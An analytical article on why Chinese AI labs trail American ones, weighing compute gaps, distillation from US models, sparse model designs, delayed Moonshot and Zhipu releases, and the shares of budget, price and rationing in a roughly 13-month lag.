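IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP uses the past relationship between compute and capability to convert this into a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each of the four doublings in a 16-fold gap. This is close to the result in the earlier example, where effective compute grows 15-fold a year and a 16-fold gap would take just over 12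 months to cross.

Researchers measure a lead only about half as long. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch AI's figure, because American labs often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

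IFP attributes about 6.5 months of the missing lead to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. On IFP's scale, 6.5 months is equivalent to having four times as many chips.

### Customers compete with training

In January 2026 Justin Lin, who was leading the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI and other American companies devote a massive amount of compute to next-generation research. At Alibaba, by contrast, "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources," he said, according to Mint. He guessed that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years.

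If a company serves its customers first, a small loss of compute can greatly reduce what is left for research. For example, a company with 100 units of compute might use 70 for customers and 30 for research. If it lost 20 units and kept the same service for customers, research would fall to 10 units, a cut of two-thirds.

Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3 came out because it was short of compute, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The pause may have protected its research, or it may only have kept the service usable for existing subscribers.

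### Sparser models

A developer can also design a model that needs less computation per token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 896 blocks called experts. Kimi K3 activates only 16 experts for each token, so it uses about 2% of its parameters. The rest take up memory but add little to the training computation.

Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient overall as Kimi K2, its model from a year earlier. K2 was already very sparse. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* says that Moonshot derived the design from scaling laws and trained the model with an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) that gets more out of each token.

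K3's gain of 2.5 times in a year is near the bottom of the range of 2 to 6 for ordinary algorithmic progress, so it is not evidence that the chip shortage made Moonshot improve faster. American labs can also copy K3's design, since Moonshot published it. Epoch AI doubts that labs with little compute find new methods faster than labs with a lot, partly because testing an idea at scale takes compute. Export controls are also not the only reason to economise. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs are short of compute because of both the controls and their limited capital.

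### Learning from stronger models

Distillation saves more compute than it used to, because American labs have changed how they train. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that they now use more than half of their compute for methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that work. A rival that distills the finished model, by training on its answers, can skip much of that trial and error. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation also frees the rival's chips for other work, because the American developer's servers generate the data.

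How much compute distillation saves depends on the task and the size of the model. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. When DeepSeek used R1 to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a competition mathematics test, close to R1's 79.8%, but the version with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. IFP's estimate of a factor of four is consistent with that, but both estimates draw on DeepSeek's R1 experiments, so they aren't independent.

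Some labs seem to distil because they lack chips. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that the shortage of chips and good data led some labs to distil from Anthropic's Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, a rule that would be harder for a small lab to follow. He reportedly wanted to avoid angering the White House, and thought that a company copying Claude could catch up but would struggle to overtake it.

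Labs would distil even if chips were cheap, and nobody has measured how much extra distillation expensive compute causes.

### The delays to Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5

Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the company expects the interval to reach 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute (report carried by The Business Times in late November). Kimi K4 might then arrive around the middle of 2027 instead of early in the year. The person said capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot has been looking for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

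The forecast suggests that Moonshot could lose roughly two-thirds of its training compute. This assumes that three of the usual six months go on training and three on preparation, and that preparation would still take three months. A 12-month interval would then leave nine months for training, and a run of the same size spread over three times as long uses a third of the computing power.

Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but has delayed it. One of Reuters' sources said American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the source said the US rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

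The rule took effect only on 19 November, with a grace period for existing data centres, so it can't explain much of Zhipu's failure to release GLM-5.5 that month. It could explain a further delay into 2027. Chan told VOA that safeguards against distillation affect labs sooner, because they interfere with the later training that produces intermediate releases, while the loss of overseas compute affects the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

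Moonshot faces both problems, so its delay doesn't measure the effect of lost compute alone. According to Reuters' sources, the safeguards have also slowed its work, and it has begun distilling from models by Google and Meta. Moonshot has denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it doesn't expect this to last. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion tokens, which is above that threshold, and a 99% cut with 1 billion, which is below it. Labs can also learn from what the safeguards don't hide. ChinaTalk explains that a developer who uses Claude to write software still sees every file Claude edits and every test it runs.

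By a rough estimate from IFP's figures, a complete stop to distillation would eventually add about 6.5 months to China's lag, while losing all overseas rentals at the end of 2026 would set the country back little more than one month. The rental loss would cut China's accessible compute from 4.6 million H100s to 3.6 million. A year later the setback would be nearly two months, because IFP had expected rentals to grow quickly. Moonshot would lose far more than the average lab.

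Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now have spare capacity. If so, Chinese labs' use of those centres is limited by rationing rather than by high prices.

Blocking distillation also increases the labs' demand for compute, because they have to replace the lost data with their own reinforcement learning. This could raise their spending in 2027 even as prices rise.

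### Price, rationing and smaller budgets

The 16-fold gap in compute divides roughly into a gap in spending, a higher cost per unit for Chinese developers, and a remainder. Moody's forecasts that American companies will spend about six times as much as Chinese ones in 2026. In 2025 they spent about ten times as much, according to UBS. Chinese developers pay perhaps 1.6 times as much per unit of compute, on average, as American developers. The table converts each part into months at IFP's rate.

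| Part of the gap | Using 2026 spending | Using 2025 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller budgets | 6 times, 8.4 months | 10 times, 10.8 months |
| Higher average cost per unit | 1.6 times, 2.2 months | 1.6 times, 2.2 months |
| Remainder, including rationing | 1.7 times, 2.4 months | None |
| Total | 16 times, 13 months | 16 times, 13 months |

The 2025 column's figure for rationing can't be right, because Tencent had money for chips that it couldn't spend that year, which makes its budget look small. The budget row therefore includes some rationing in both columns. The calculation also compares one year's spending with chips companies bought over several years, and that spending covers compute for shopping, advertising and other services as well as AI labs.

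The cost row shows only how much less compute the same money buys in China. How much more compute developers would use at American prices depends on their elasticity. At an elasticity of -0.2, they would use 10% more and the lag would shrink by less than half a month. At -1, it would shrink by 2.2 months, and for a lab at -2, by 4.4 months. These figures use the average cost. If every unit cost 2.5 to 4 times the American price, as an additional unit probably did in late 2026, a developer with an elasticity of -0.5 would be two to three months further behind than at American prices.

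Some of the rationing is directly visible. The H200s stored in Hong Kong would have added nearly a quarter to Chinese companies' computing power, worth about one month to the labs if they had got their usual share. Losing all overseas rentals would set them back about another month. This total of about two months leaves out the Blackwell chips that the United States never licensed, which are probably the ones Chinese developers wanted most, and nobody knows how many they would have bought.

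Based on these numbers, price seems to account for half a month to two months of the 13 months for the larger developers, and rationing for at least two months and possibly several more. Smaller budgets probably account for most of the rest, but some budgets are small because of the chip shortage. When Moonshot paused new subscriptions for lack of compute, it gave up revenue that could have helped pay for K4.
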